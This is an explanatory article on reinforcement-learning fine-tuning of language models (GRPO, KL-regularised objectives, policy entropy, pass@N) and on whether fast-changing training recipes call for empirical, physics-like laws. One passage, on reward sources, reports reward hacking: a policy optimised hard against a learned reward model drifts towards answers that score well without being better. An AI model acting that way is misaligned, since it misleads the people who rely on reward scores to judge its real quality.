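# Empirical, physics-like theories of fast-changing AI training methods

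## How language models are fine-tuned by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. The model writes answers to many prompts, an automated system scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Companies first used this stage to make chatbots helpful and polite, and later put far more computing power into it, mainly to improve mathematics, programming and long reasoning. The methods change quickly, and several research groups have looked for simple quantitative laws that describe the results before a full mathematical theory exists. These laws relate a few measurable quantities: reward, computing effort, the randomness of the model's choices, and its distance from the starting model.

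Before reinforcement learning, a language model goes through pretraining, in which an optimiser adjusts billions of parameters so that the model gives high probability to each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous body of text. The trained model assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, and text is generated by sampling from these probabilities one token at a time. In reinforcement learning, a rule that assigns probabilities in this way is called a policy. The base model is the policy before reinforcement learning begins.

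### One training step

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), is the method to learn first. A training step works as follows.

1. Take a batch of prompts and sample a group of G answers to each from the current policy. Sampling is random, so the answers differ.
2. Score every answer, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
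3. Compute each answer's advantage, its reward relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

4. Change the parameters slightly, so that answers with a positive advantage become more probable and answers with a negative one less.

Suppose the prompt is "What is 17 × 24?" and four sampled answers end in 408, 398, 418 and 408. A checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each wrong answer about −0.58, so a correct answer is reinforced more strongly when correct answers are rare. If all four had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

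Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an online textbook, reduces the update in step 4 to one line. With $\theta$ for the parameters, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, it is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The gradient is the direction in parameter space that makes a token more likely, and the advantage sets the sign and size of the update. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a correct answer contains unnecessary steps, the update reinforces them too, and only averaging over many samples can distinguish useful tokens from useless ones.

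Generating text is slow, so training software usually makes several updates from one round of samples. After the first update those samples come from a slightly outdated policy. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's probability under the current policy and under the policy that wrote it, and it clips the ratio to keep any one update small. For each token the algorithm maximises

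$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token might have had probability 0.50 when the model wrote it. The objective stops pushing that probability up once it reaches 0.60 if the answer has positive advantage, and stops pushing it down once it reaches 0.40 if the advantage is negative.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) shows the scale of this training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model for 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step. The software generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, so by the time the last batch was used, the policy that had generated it was fifteen updates old. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, the model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

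### Where the reward comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of answers. RLHF suits qualities that no program can check, such as tone or helpfulness. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program computes the score by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or by running code against a set of tests. Lambert notes that both methods use the same policy-gradient algorithms.

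A learned reward model is only an approximation, so a policy optimized hard against it can drift towards answers that score well without being better, a failure known as reward hacking. DeepSeek had seen this happen in large runs and did not use learned reward models for its reasoning tasks. It did use them for general helpfulness and safety, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of a second reinforcement-learning stage. The labels for its helpfulness model came from another language model judging pairs of answers, so "human feedback" describes that setup loosely. Verifiable rewards are also imperfect, because a program that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a correct result from faulty reasoning.

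### Learning from one's own outputs

Supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, trains a model to imitate a set of example answers that stays fixed throughout training. In reinforcement learning, the policy (the model being trained) generates its own training data, and each update changes what it will generate next.

A policy can earn rewards only for answers it samples. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a success, and the other groups yield no gradient. As the model improves, some of these hard prompts start to yield a gradient while easy ones stop, so the effective training set changes even though the list of prompts stays the same. Two runs that differ early by chance therefore go on to train on different data.

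*DeepSeekMath* directly compares two ways of sampling training data. In the first, the researchers sampled answers once from the initial model and trained on the correct ones. In the second, they kept sampling new answers from the current model as it trained, again using only the correct ones. The two methods performed similarly early in training, when their data were still similar, but later the second performed clearly better. The test covered one small model, with 1.3 billion parameters, and two benchmarks.

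### Entropy, KL divergence and Pass@N

Policy entropy measures how uncertain the model's next-token choices are. At a single position, where token $v$ has probability $p(v)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \log p(v)$$

and policy entropy is the average of this over the positions in sampled answers. Take a vocabulary of just two tokens. If the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). At 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33, and at 0.99 and 0.01 it is 0.06. Near zero, the policy almost always picks the same token, the answers in a group come out nearly alike, and the advantages that drive learning tend to vanish.

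The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities $P$ lies from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

If training moves the two-token policy from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), the divergence of the trained policy from the starting one is 0.37. The divergence of the starting policy from the trained one is 0.51, so the order has to be stated. Because a real model has too many possible answers to sum over, engineers estimate the divergence by sampling answers from the trained policy, computing the log-probability of each under both policies, and averaging the difference.

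KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed from its starting point, and it can grow even when entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's choices are, stays the same. For example, a policy that goes from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) has the same entropy as before, but its KL divergence from the start is 1.76.

Accuracy also has two versions, pass@1 and pass@N. Pass@1 is the share of problems a model solves in one attempt. A single attempt is noisy, so researchers often average over several. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) averages over 16 attempts at each of 1,000 held-out problems. Pass@N is the share of problems the model solves at least once in N attempts. If attempts at a problem are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^N$.

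Pass@1 and Pass@N can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model solves each of two test problems in 30% of its attempts. Its Pass@1 is 30% and its Pass@16 is over 99%. If, after training, the model always solves the first problem and never solves the second, Pass@1 rises to 50% and Pass@16 falls to 50%. In DeepSeek's 2024 experiments, reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of a majority vote over many answers but left Pass@N (which DeepSeek called Pass@K) unchanged. The researchers took this as a sign that training had made correct answers more frequent without adding much fundamental ability. They also suspected that their setup contributed to the result, because it reused questions from an earlier training stage and sampled answers in a simple way.

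### The penalty for drifting

Many versions of reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, GRPO in its original form among them, include a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the starting model. The KL-regularised objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $y$ is now a whole answer and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. This problem has an exact solution, which Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, derives in a few lines. Define a new policy by reweighting the reference:

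$$\pi_\star(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the objective and regrouping gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\star)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies agree, so the best policy is $\pi_\star$.

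Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The optimum raises that probability to 0.40 when $\beta = 1$, to 0.65 when $\beta = 0.5$, and to above 0.999 when $\beta = 0.1$. Two answers with equal rewards keep the ratio of their starting probabilities, so if one correct proof was three times as likely as another, it still is. An answer with zero probability under the starting model stays at zero, however high its reward.

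This optimum describes some training runs more closely than others. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in 2024 and to 0.001 for R1-Zero, where it also replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also changes the objective, so the formula fits less closely. Many recent reasoning and agent models, including the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no KL penalty. Without the penalty, $\pi_\star$ is no longer the target, though one can still measure the distance to the starting model.

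### What a recipe contains

A recipe is a complete set of training choices, only some of which the GRPO formula specifies. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom did the work at Meta, assembled a recipe called ScaleRL while studying how reward grows with computation, and its main parts are typical of such recipes.

| Part | What it settles | Choice in ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | How advantages turn into a gradient, and how much each token or answer counts | A policy-gradient loss called CISPO, with equal weight for each prompt |
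| Clipping | How strongly the probability ratio can affect an update | An upper cap on the ratio; every token keeps some gradient |
| Batch | Prompts per update and answers per prompt | 48 prompts with 16 answers each; 2,048 prompts in the largest run |
| Precision | How many bits represent each number | 32 bits in the final layer |
| Asynchronous generation | How outdated the policy that writes the answers may be | At most 8 updates |
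| Data | Which prompts to use and when to drop them | About 53,000 mathematics problems, minus any that the model already solves at least 90% of the time |
| Length and schedule | How long answers may run, and which settings change during training | A forced stop after 12,288 tokens of reasoning |

Some of these seemingly minor details affect training. The original GRPO averages the loss within each answer before averaging across answers, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer receives a hundredth of the penalty given to each token in a wrong 100-token answer. Dividing by a fixed length or averaging over all tokens removes this bias. The clipping range also varies widely. A common value of $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, but the first reinforcement-learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1* used 10, at which the lower limit can never bind. Schedules can also have visible effects. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's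 maximum answer length at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped.

Numerical precision matters because large runs use one program to generate text quickly and another to compute updates. These programs round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical parameters. The ratio $\rho$ therefore differs from 1 before any learning, and the small errors add up over thousands of tokens.

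Asynchronous generation has a similar effect for a different reason. Some answers take far longer to generate than others, so processors would sit idle if every update waited for the slowest. Engineers therefore let one set of processors generate continuously while another trains, and accept answers from a policy a few updates old. The derivation of the update, however, assumes that every answer comes from the current policy. Lambert says perfect synchronisation is technically impossible anyway, and describes recent empirical results with language models as "slightly outside of the theoretical proofs".

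## What an empirical, physics-like theory is, and the case for one

The proofs behind reinforcement learning assume conditions that large training runs don't meet, but engineers still have to decide how long to train, on which prompts, and with how much computing power. Some researchers want to answer these questions with the method of early physicists, which is to measure a few quantities, look for a simple relation between them, and check it on new data. This method produces a different kind of knowledge from a proof or an explanation.

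### Theorems, mechanisms, laws and fits

A theorem follows by proof from explicit assumptions, so no experiment can refute it. An experiment can only show that a particular run breaks those assumptions. For example, the formula for the best KL-regularised policy is a theorem, and a run without a KL penalty breaks its assumptions.

A mechanism is a causal account of how the parts of a system produce its behaviour, such as the account of why learning slows when policy entropy nears zero. That account is correct but not quantitative, so nobody could use it to predict the step at which a run will stall.

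An empirical law is a simple quantitative relation between measured quantities, found by experiment and tested on data not used to fit it. A curve fit is only a formula with parameters adjusted to match the data in hand. Every law starts as a fit, and the formula alone does not show whether it is a law or only a fit, but four tests help distinguish them.

1. The formula has few adjustable parameters compared with the number of data points. With enough parameters it could match any data, so a good match would mean nothing.
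2. Its authors state the range in which they expect it to hold. Otherwise they can explain away any failure.
3. It predicts data that the fit did not use, ideally beyond the fitted range.
4. It survives changed conditions, such as another model, dataset or algorithm. A law may also keep its form while its constants change, which is weaker but still useful.

*Phenomenological Theories*, by the philosopher Bunge, discusses an old comparison of theories to boxes with dials on the outside. The dials stand for observable properties, and the pieces inside stand for hypothetical ones such as atomic weight. An empirical law relates the dials' readings to each other, while a mechanism describes the pieces inside. A neural network is an unusual case because anyone with its files can open the box and read every parameter, although there are billions of them.

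### Two laws that came before their explanations

In the late sixteenth century the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades recording the positions of the planets. Johannes Kepler worked through the records, and in 1619 he published his third law, which relates a planet's period $T$ (the time it takes to circle the Sun) to its average distance $a$. With $T$ in years and $a$ in multiples of the Earth's distance, it is

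$$T^2 = a^3$$

Kepler had no correct explanation for it. Isaac Newton derived it from gravity in 1687, 68 years later.

For comparison, an ordinary quadratic curve fit has three coefficients, enough to match Mars, Jupiter and Saturn exactly. The table extends both formulas to Uranus (discovered in 1781) and Neptune (1846), which Kepler did not know about.

| Planet | Distance | Actual period (years) | Kepler's law | Quadratic through the first three |
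|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 11.87 | 11.86 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.46 | 29.45 | 29.46 |
| Uranus | 19.19 | 84.0 | 84.1 | 91 |
| Neptune | 30.07 | 164.8 | 164.9 | 199 |

The quadratic is slightly more accurate than the law on the three planets used for fitting, but its predictions for the new planets are off by 9% and about 20%.

Kepler's law also holds for the moons of Jupiter, with one difference. Callisto is 4.465 times as far from Jupiter as Io is, and takes 9.43 times as long to go round, just as the exponent requires. The constant, though, is about 1,047 times larger than for the planets. Newton's derivation explains why. On a circular orbit, gravity supplies exactly the force needed to bend the path:

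$$\frac{GMm}{a^2} = m\,\frac{4\pi^2 a}{T^2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T^2 = \frac{4\pi^2}{GM}\,a^3$$

The constant depends on $M$, the mass of the central body. The Sun is about 1,047 times as massive as Jupiter, so the constant for the Sun's planets differs from the one for Jupiter's moons. Without the derivation, an astronomer would have to measure the constant for each new system. A law of model training could well be similar, with a form that holds across models and constants that researchers have to refit for each one.

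A rule that has made successful predictions can still fail on new cases. In 1766 Johann Titius noticed that the planets' distances from the Sun, in astronomical units, lie close to $0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n$, with an exception for Mercury. The formula put the next planet beyond Saturn at 19.6, and Uranus, discovered later, is at 19.2. It also gave a distance of 2.8, where no planet was known, and astronomers found the asteroid Ceres there in 1801. But it put Neptune at 38.8, and Neptune is at 30.1. The rule had few parameters and two successful predictions, but no known mechanism, so nobody could tell where it would stop working.

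Robert Boyle's gas law of 1662 had a longer wait for its explanation. At a fixed temperature, the pressure of a gas times its volume stays constant. Daniel Bernoulli proposed the right mechanism in 1738, but it became standard physics only in the 1850s. A gas is $N$ molecules of mass $m$ bouncing around in a container, and adding up their impacts on the walls gives

$$PV = \tfrac{1}{3}\,N m\,\overline{v^2}$$

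The mean squared speed $\overline{v^2}$ depends only on temperature, so Boyle's law follows. The derivation treats molecules as points that do not attract each other, so the law should fail when their size or attraction matters. At 500 atmospheres, air at room temperature takes up about 30% more space than Boyle's law predicts.

In a 2026 interview with the AI company Imbue, the deep-learning theorist Jamie Simon argued that once chemists had the gas laws, they could guess that gases consist of molecules. Starting from a theory of molecules and arriving at the idea of pressure would have been much harder, Simon argued, comparing the problem to those string theory faces.

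### Laws that hold while one cause acts

Philosophers call a law like Boyle's phenomenological because it describes what happens in a given kind of situation. Fundamental laws are the few general ones that scientists use to explain the rest. *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (Cartwright, 1983) argues that phenomenological laws are truer than fundamental ones.

Her main example, from the essay *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?*, is gravity. The law of gravitation gives the force between two masses, and Coulomb's law gives the force between two electric charges. If two bodies have both mass and charge, neither law gives the actual force between them, and inside an atom the law of gravitation is far off. Adding "if no other forces are at work" makes the law of gravitation true, but then it covers only the simplest cases. Cartwright concludes that there is a trade-off between truth and explanatory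 power.

Engineers, she notes, mostly get by with phenomenological laws. An engineering colleague estimated for her that the statistical mechanics of the day could not handle 90% of engineering systems. For diffusion, engineers use Fick's law of 1855, by which a substance flows from high concentration $c$ to low:

$$J = -D\,\frac{dc}{dx}$$

This law has a hidden condition as well, because it holds only while a difference in concentration is the sole cause of flow. If the temperature also varies from place to place, that drives a flow of its own, known as the Soret effect, and the equation needs another term:

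$$J = -D\,\frac{dc}{dx} - D'\,\frac{dT}{dx}$$

Here simple addition works. Cartwright's point is that it often does not, and that no general method exists for combining such laws.

Her analysis supports measured laws by undermining the idea that a relation is second-rate until somebody derives it. But it also implies that a law from a controlled experiment may fail as soon as a second cause comes into play. Someone who fits reward against compute holds the rest of the recipe fixed. If next month's recipe has a new loss and new data, there may be no correction term that makes the fitted law apply to it.

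Cartwright's claim about fundamental laws is controversial, and the philosopher Hoefer has defended the traditional view that true fundamental laws govern matter everywhere. This part of the dispute hardly matters for neural networks, because their fundamental law is the update rule in the training code, which people wrote. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than opacity. Cartwright's engineers were in much the same position, because they accepted their equations but could not use them.

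### The argument in five premises

The case for measured laws of fine-tuning comes down to five premises, the last of which carries the practical conclusion.

1. Training methods change within months.
2. Proofs take longer, and they assume things that practice breaks.
3. Aggregate quantities, such as average reward, still follow simple relations.
4. These relations last long enough to guide decisions.
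5. Explanation can come after measurement, so measured laws are the practical route for now, with derivation to follow.

Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis at the University of British Columbia, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, describes the speed of change most plainly, in a section titled "Rapidly Evolving Algorithms Call for Physics-like Theories". It starts with Trust Region Policy Optimization (2015), which had strong guarantees for classical reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) followed in 2017 with similar backing. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, came in 2023 and is equivalent to PPO only in an ideal setting. Ren then names fourteen descendants of DPO and GRPO, nearly all from 2024 and 2025. One of them, GPG, drops both the clipping and the KL penalty.

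Ren mostly criticizes proofs for their assumptions. Many theorems assume that training runs until it reaches the best possible parameters, but engineers stop once results on held-out data are good enough. Theorems also tend to assume that the data is well-behaved and that there is more of it than anyone has.

A classical bound shows how little a correct theorem can tell an engineer. Take a classifier whose parameters occupy $k$ bits, trained on $n$ independent examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

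$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For a billion parameters of 16 bits each and 50,000 examples, the square root is about 333. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem is true but puts no useful limit on the error. The bound is this loose because it has to cover every possible dataset, including one with random labels, and real datasets are very different from that. Sharper bounds exist, but they need further assumptions. This is why Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of the average case to rigorous bounds on the worst case. If people or AI systems wrote proofs much faster, that would reduce the lag in time, but the proofs would still be about idealised recipes.

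The premise about simple relations has good support in pretraining, where a language model's loss falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network. Averaging helps make such quantities measurable. If a model makes 16 independent attempts at each of 1,000 problems, chance moves its average accuracy by less than half a percentage point. But a steady average need not obey a simple formula. Simon and colleagues warn that most aggregate statistics do not, or at least do not seem to until someone plots them against the right quantity. The famous laws of physics are also a biased sample, since nobody teaches the hundreds of apparent regularities that turned out not to hold.

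The premise that such relations last has the least support in these writings. In the Imbue interview, Simon points to the large companies, which have whole teams measuring how the best settings change with model size, and calls their results "a protean version of theory". He compares the practice to testing a small model of a bridge before building the real one. The existence of these teams shows that companies find the relations worth measuring, but most of the experience comes from pretraining. Ren asks for "fast-adapting" theories, and so more or less concedes that a theory will have to change along with the methods.

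The faster training recipes change, the less time a law fitted to one of them stays useful. Such a law can still be useful if it holds for longer than it takes to measure it and act on it. For example, if a team needs three weeks to fit a relation that then holds for six months, it can use the relation to plan several runs. A relation may also keep holding after the recipe changes, if it never depended on the part that changed.

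The claim that explanation can wait rests on cases like Kepler's and Boyle's, but fine-tuning methods may not last as long as the phenomena in those cases. The planets kept to their orbits for the 68 years between Kepler's law and Newton's derivation of it. A theorist who sets out to derive a law of GRPO can't be sure that anyone will still be using GRPO when the derivation is finished.

### The alchemy dispute

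Researchers argued over much of this before reinforcement learning on language models was common. In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht received a test-of-time award for a paper at NIPS, the main machine-learning conference. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Researchers had many tricks that worked but little idea why they worked.

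Yann LeCun, who worked on AI at Facebook, thought this was insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions nearly always come before the theory of them, as the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, and the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He added that machine-learning researchers had dropped neural networks for over ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training them would converge, and had turned to methods with better proofs but worse results. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know they are somewhere else.

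Rahimi wrote in *Response to Yann LeCun* that he did not think the problem was "one of theory". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Rahimi and Recht (2017) went further, writing that rigour, for them, meant above all better empiricism. They had in mind experimental physicists, who run controlled experiments to explain a complex system, and they did not want the field to slow down.

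The addendum also illustrates this point with one of the examples of unstable training, which had followed a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced the instability to an ordinary software bug. An optimiser setting that should have been 0.999 had been rounded to 1, which caused divisions by zero. Two other examples looked the same from the outside, but in those, merely adding numbers in a different order led training to very different solutions.

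Rahimi and Recht also observed that practitioners adjust the design of a network until the usual optimiser can train it, so an optimiser that reduces training error faster may do worse on new data. The parts of a recipe are adapted to each other, and an experimenter who swaps one may change how the others behave. This is Cartwright's problem again, and it matters for any law of training. In a later talk, according to the news report *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works. This is a sensible way to find the parts that matter, but it can miss effects that appear only when two parts change together.

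Three years after the speech, the physicist Zdeborová wrote in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* that learning theorists had very high standards of rigour and engineers wanted lower test error, so few people were doing experiments simply to understand what was going on. Zdeborová urged physicists to fill this gap with refined experiments and simplified models. The standard example of such a model is the Ising model, which omits nearly all the detail of real magnets but still explains why they lose their magnetism when heated.

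This argument for physicists' methods does not rely on the speed of change. Zdeborová attributes most of the progress of the preceding two decades to more data and faster computers, and says the basic design of networks had been known since the early days.

### What recent proponents want

Ren comes closest to the full argument, but does not ask for fitted laws. In the thesis, Ren looks for qualitative patterns using "force analysis", which works out how one training step on one example changes the model's output on another, then adds up such changes over time. One result is the squeezing effect. Suppose a model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and an update penalises the third. A gradient step on the scores behind these probabilities lowers the third score and raises each of the others in proportion to its probability. With a step size of 1, the new probabilities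 are about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The second token loses probability even though the update did not penalise it, and the first gains what the other two lose.

In the terms used here, that is a good mechanism. It explains how penalising wrong answers can make a model favour its already likely answers even more, but it does not predict the reward a run will reach. Ren describes the physics-like approach as using approximate models that help explain and predict, which includes empirical laws but also many other kinds of model.

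Ziming Liu, another advocate of a "physics of AI", compares the field to astronomy in Tycho Brahe's time, with observations but few laws, and considers talk of a Newtonian mechanics premature (Liu, 2025, *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*). He thinks even the observations are poor, because most people record only a handful of performance scores. Scaling let the field skip understanding, which Liu calls a "cognitive debt". He also blames publication culture, because journals and conferences favor either better performance or a complete story, and so researchers discard many odd findings that others could have built on. He proposes publishing small, reproducible observations without requiring them to be immediately useful.

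That last condition sets Liu apart from anyone who wants laws to plan next month's training run. He also prefers toy models, ideally small enough for a single notebook and an ordinary processor. One objection is that findings in small models may not carry over to large ones. Liu (2026), in *What's the difference*, replies that an effect can grow with scale, shrink, or turn into a different effect with the same cause. Critics focus on the effects that shrink, while he is, in his own words, betting on the others. In a later essay, *When should I use physics of AI?*, Liu calls the approach one method among several, to be used "when it works".

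*Science of Deep Learning*, a University of Maryland dissertation, advocates a phenomenological approach that combines observation with theoretical model-building.

### Learning mechanics and its critics

Simon and colleagues have the most ambitious programme. In April 2026 they argued that a mathematical theory of deep learning is emerging, and proposed calling it learning mechanics. They draw on five strands of research: simplified networks that can be solved exactly, limits such as infinitely wide networks, simple empirical laws, methods for separating the effects of different training settings, and behaviour that recurs across many kinds of network. The empirical laws also give theorists problems to solve.

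They also list seven properties that a finished theory should have. A fitted law of fine-tuning would have only some of them.

| Requirement | What it means | A fitted law of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Follows from a first-principles description of training | No |
| Mathematical | Makes unambiguous quantitative statements | Yes |
| Predictive | Makes claims that simple, repeatable measurements support | If it succeeds on unseen data |
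| Comprehensive | Covers training, internal representations and final weights together | No |
| Intuitive | Is simple and illuminating | Simple, but gives no reasons |
| Useful | Helps engineers, for instance by reducing trial and error | Within its range |
| Humble | Is explicit about where it breaks down | If its authors state a range |

So the programme supports the search for such laws but also aims beyond them. Its evidence also comes mostly from other kinds of training. The paper's open questions include whether solvable models could usefully apply to reinforcement learning. Simon's view of the speed of change is nearly the opposite of Ren's. Simon told Imbue that a theory should be possible now because methods for training large systems had largely converged, and that the science had been harder while people were still working those methods out. Both can be right if pretraining has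 settled down and fine-tuning has not, but then the best evidence for simple laws comes from the part of training that changes least.

The paper responds to several objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. The paper replies that deep learning's success is recent and that major sciences have usually taken decades to develop. Another is that language models are too complicated. For these, the paper proposes "local theories" of single parts, which can be useful long before anyone understands the whole. A third is that AI may understand itself before people understand it. The paper considers a period in which human experts work with AI more likely.

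*Quick Paper Review*, a critical response posted within days on an AI safety research forum, found the case for some theory stronger than the case for a useful one. It argued that learning mechanics had so far mostly explained facts that people already knew. The main exception is a method for carrying settings over from small models to large ones, and the reviewer thought that even this could have been found by experiment or from a toy model. Engineers had also told the reviewer that the academic theories were of no use for large language models. These complaints weaken the hope of deriving laws more than the case for measuring them, since, if the reviewer is right, engineers could have found the field's best practical result by measurement.

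A commenter on the review concluded instead that theorists should study the data more and the learning process less, drawing on a distinction from statistical physics. Almost any collection of molecules will behave like a gas under the right conditions, and the details of the molecules hardly matter, whereas the strength at which a piece of metal fractures can depend sensitively on that particular piece. The reviewer replied by asking why anyone should assume that an adequate explanation exists at all. In fine-tuning, it is also unclear whether the laws themselves are general. A relation between reward and computing effort might hold across recipes, like the gas law, or it might need measuring again for every recipe, like fracture strength.

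## Whether training methods really change faster than theory

Ren supports the claim of rapid change with a list of new algorithms, but a long list of papers mainly shows that researchers publish quickly. The argument for measured laws also requires that engineers adopt the changes, that the changes invalidate existing proofs, and that new proofs arrive too late to be useful.

### The sequence of recipes

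OpenAI set the pattern with InstructGPT in March 2022. It trained a model to imitate human demonstrations, trained a reward model on human comparisons, and then ran PPO against that reward model. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) follows the leading recipes from there to June 2026 and finds that they changed more in the final year than in the previous three.

| First public | Method | What it changed |
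|---|---|---|
| 2017, in chatbots from 2022 | PPO-based RLHF | Clipped probability ratios allow several updates per batch, and a second network, the critic, estimates advantages |
| 2023 | DPO | Trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers, with no reward model and no sampling |
| February 2024 | GRPO | Replaces the critic with the average reward of a group of answers |
| March 2025 | DAPO | Raises the upper clipping limit, skips prompts whose answers all score the same, counts all tokens equally, and adjusts rewards for overlong answers |
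| June 2025 | CISPO | Caps the probability ratio, so that clipped tokens keep their gradient |
| July 2025 | GSPO | Uses one ratio for the whole answer instead of one per token |
| August to October 2025 | Mismatch corrections | Reweight or discard tokens on which the generating and training programs disagree |
| January 2026 | Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | Trains specialists separately, then merges them into one model |

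Most of the changes made in 2025 fix particular failures. With a clipping limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round of updates, so rare words that might start a new line of reasoning gain very little. DAPO raises the limit so that their probabilities can increase further. If a rare token in a good answer has risen from 0.01 to 0.015, its ratio is 1.5 and GRPO stops reinforcing it, whereas CISPO caps the ratio and keeps training on the token. GSPO helps with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many sub-networks. A small parameter change can send a token through different sub-networks and make its ratio jump. GSPO uses the geometric mean of the ratios in an answer, so a tenfold jump in one token's ratio changes the mean for a 1,000-token answer by only 0.2%.

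The main change of 2026 reorganises the whole stage by training separate specialists and then combining their abilities in one model. According to Lambert and Timbers, a single run that mixes mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves some abilities while weakening others. The developers of MiMo-V2-Flash therefore trained about six specialists. They then had one student model write its own answers and moved its next-token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek-V4 followed in April with more than ten specialists, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) notes that each of them was still trained with GRPO. Not every developer has switched, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, from June, is closer to the recipe of *DeepSeek-R1*.

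The software around the algorithm has also changed. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that updates the weights while the model is still writing, so the beginning and end of one answer may come from different policies. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) run, the sampled tokens were on average five policy versions out of date. Yet that run used a GRPO-style method, as did *K2-Horizon* (2026), also from November.

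Pan (2026), in *From RL Papers to Framework Code*, measured how many new methods reach the software that people train with. Of 769 papers from 2025 that proposed a general method, 31 had reached at least one of seven open-source frameworks by October 2026. The number of such papers per quarter grew from 72 to 386 over five quarters, but only five to seven from each quarter reached a framework within 180 days. Those that got in took a median of 30 days, and GSPO took three days. Developers later removed only 4 of 114 additions, so frameworks mostly keep old methods as they add new ones. A method's presence in a framework doesn't show that anyone uses it, and many large companies train on private software that Pan could not see.

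The first premise therefore holds, but the pace is closer to thirty adopted changes a year than to several hundred. Engineers can start using a method within weeks of its publication, which leaves very little time to prove anything about it first.

### What the theorems assume

Theory has moved much more slowly than the methods. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE, the ancestor of PPO and GRPO, in 1992. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proved 27 years later that a simple version eventually reaches the best policy, and *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) showed how fast. PPO dates from 2017, and a convergence proof that covers its reuse of shuffled samples appeared in February 2026. GRPO dates from 2024, and the first global guarantees for stylised versions of it appeared in November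 2026. The lag has shrunk from 27 years to less than three, but each proof covers a simpler algorithm than the one in use.

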